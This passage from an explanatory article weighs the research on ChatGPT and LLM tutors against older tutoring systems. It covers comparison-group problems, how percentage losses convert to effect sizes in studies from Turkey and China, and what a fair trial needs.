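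Part of the explanation may be that a "standardized" test can still closely match what a course teaches. Lawson and colleagues describe a ten-week programme that taught students to write argumentative essays and ended with a standardized writing test that asked for one. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between types of test, or between short and long studies, so the pattern is less settled for chatbots than for tutoring systems.

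### What the comparison group did

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, compare the ChatGPT studies with the older research on tutoring systems. They argue that an effect can be interpreted only if the study describes exactly what the students did with the chatbot, describes what the comparison group did, and uses a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments they audited from Deng and colleagues' review met all three conditions. They conclude that the average effect may overstate or understate the benefit.

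These studies used ChatGPT for very different kinds of teaching. In some it corrected grammar, in others it suggested how to structure an essay, and in others it led a tutoring conversation. Tutoring systems also vary, but a reader who knows that a program checks each step and gives hints knows roughly what its students did.

Lawson and colleagues checked the 63 comparisons in Deng and colleagues' review for differences in teaching that had nothing to do with the chatbot. For example, they would count two groups as unequal if one could look things up in ChatGPT while solving problems and the other had no help, because a textbook or search engine might have produced the same gain. Teaching methods were unequal in 19 comparisons, and 18 of those favoured the ChatGPT group. Another 33 gave too little information to tell whether the methods were equal.

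Because so much information is missing, the share of well-matched comparisons could be anywhere from 10%, if every gap in the description counts as a fault, to 68%, if none does.

There are too few comparisons to show whether unequal teaching produced the gains. Teaching was clearly unequal in 11 of the 27 comparisons in which the ChatGPT group learned significantly more, and clearly equal in only one. It was also unequal in two of the nine ties, and clearly equal in none. Joshua Weidlich co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent of each other.

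Much of this criticism would also apply to the trials of tutoring systems. Schools using Cognitive Tutor had different feedback, problems and teacher training from schools using an ordinary textbook, so a strict reader would call that comparison unequal too. Lawson and colleagues accept that such a study can show that a whole package works, as long as nobody attributes the effect to a single part of it.

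When chatbot effect sizes are compared with those of tutoring systems, undescribed comparison groups are a bigger problem than unequal methods. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's average effect sizes for tutoring systems among college students ranged from 0.86 against no instruction to −0.25 against a human tutor. A ChatGPT study whose comparison group is described only as "traditional instruction" could belong almost anywhere in that range.

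A well-matched study can also compare the chatbot with an unusually strong alternative. In one study that Lawson and colleagues praise, students discussed an image-processing technique with either ChatGPT or a teacher trained to teach through dialogue. Equal results in the two groups would be good for ChatGPT, but they would be bad if the comparison group had received no teaching.

### Percentages and standard deviations

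News reports usually give the harm from chatbots as a percentage, which can also make effects of very different sizes look similar. The exam loss was 17% (0.19 SD) in Turkey and 20% (1.4 SD) in the Chinese county. Strömberg and colleagues describe their percentages as similar to those in earlier research.

The link between the two scales is:

effect size = percentage change ÷ (SD as a percentage of the average score)

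In Turkey, the comparison group averaged 32.1 on the exam, with a standard deviation (SD) of 27.7. A 17% fall from that average is about a fifth of an SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the loss could be between 0.04 and 0.35 SD.

The percentage is large partly because the exam was hard. If every student had scored 30 points more on an easier exam, the same 5.4-point loss would have been 9%, and the effect size would still have been 0.19.

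In China, a fall of 20 points on a scale with an average of 100 equals 1.4 SD, so one SD is about 14 points. The SD was this small because each score was a student's average over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than marks in any single subject because a student who is strong in mathematics and weak in history has a middling average.

If all the subjects have the same SD, the amount of shrinkage depends on the number of subjects (k) and on how strongly marks in different subjects correlate (r):

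SD of the average = SD of one subject × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k]

Strömberg and colleagues report that the SD of the average across eight subjects was roughly half the SD in a single subject, so the single-subject SD was about 28 points and the 20-point fall was about 0.7 SD. The ratio would be 35% if the subjects were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

| Exam result | Loss | SD as a share of the average score | Effect size |
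|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, one mathematics exam | 17% | 86% | −0.19 |
| China, average of seven to nine subjects | 20% | 14% | −1.4 |
| China, measured against the SD of one subject | 20% | about 28% | about −0.7 |

Both Chinese effect sizes are correct, but only the 0.7 should be compared with trials of tutors, which nearly always test a single subject. The 1.4 means that a student would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 8th in a ranking by overall marks. The entrance exam losses of 18% and 24%, which equal 1.3 and 1.5 SD, probably shouldn't be compared directly with the tutoring trials either.

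Even an effect size of 0.7 is more than three times the loss in Turkey. For the SD to halve when scores are averaged across eight subjects, the correlation between subjects would have to be only about 0.14, which is oddly low because students who do well in one subject usually do well in others. Differences in difficulty between exams may have widened the spread within each subject and lowered the apparent correlation.

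### How often researchers test what lasts

Many studies of generative tutors don't measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited 88 papers on tutors that teach through conversation. In 77 (88%), researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching, for example by rating whether a reply found the student's mistake and gave useful guidance. Only 34 (39%) reported any later result for the learner or the task. That category includes success on the task, so the share that measured learning may be lower.

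Adak and colleagues order the evidence by what it measures, from the quality of single replies, through what students do next and what they learn, to whether they can use it on new kinds of problem (transfer). They found the least evidence on transfer and on delayed retention, which is what students still remember some time later.

High ratings for a tutor's teaching are weaker evidence of learning than a test is. One tutor in the audit engaged students more than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term.

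The audit also casts doubt on treating these tutors as a new generation of tutoring system. Only 20 of the 88 papers described a tutor that explicitly estimated what the student knew, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did later. Only nine papers measured an outcome for a tutor that made such an estimate, responded to it and had a stated teaching strategy. Cognitive Tutor has done all three since the 1990s. Many of the audited papers come from computer science, where researchers often aim to improve one component, so the 39% doesn't describe all trials in schools. Adak and colleagues conclude from the studies with human learners that these tutors can improve learning under the right conditions.

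### What a fair comparison needs

An average from chatbot studies is comparable to one from trials of tutoring systems only if the underlying studies share four features.

1. Students take the final test without AI. Otherwise the score includes the chatbot's own work.

2. The study states what the comparison group did. Ordinary teaching is the right comparison for a school that might replace some lessons, and the same software without AI is the right one for judging what the AI adds.

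3. Some time passes between the help and the test. A year-long trial of a tutoring system has a delay built in, because the final test covers work from months earlier. In a one-hour experiment, researchers have to call students back, as Contractor and Reyes did after a week.

4. Researchers assign students, classes or schools at random and keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. Bastani and colleagues did this even for five class sessions that did not get the planned treatment, in some cases because laptops arrived late. Leaving out students who ignored a tutor would instead compare willing students with everyone else.

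Some of the older trials don't meet this standard. Kulik and Fletcher included studies without random assignment, and their effect size of 0.66 comes mostly from locally developed tests, so it is a generous estimate to compare chatbots against.

| Study | Test without AI | Comparison group | Delay before the test | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics classes in Turkey | yes | textbook and notes | none | yes |
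| Middlebury undergraduates | yes | websites without AI | a week | yes |
| AI tutor in NUMI | yes | same software without AI | a week | yes |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | yes | usual remedial lessons | up to a term | yes |
| Chinese county | yes | students who never used AI | up to a month | no |

The Khanmigo trial is the closest counterpart to the large trial of Cognitive Tutor in algebra. Both ran for two years in ordinary schools, used a standardized mathematics test and compared a whole programme with what schools were already doing. In the second year, the effect was 0.20 SD for Cognitive Tutor and 0.08 SD for Khanmigo.

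The older software has the larger estimated effect, but both estimates are imprecise and Khanmigo had the harder comparison. On this evidence, the two programmes differ by perhaps a tenth of an SD in either direction, far less than the advantage that the pooled ChatGPT studies suggest.
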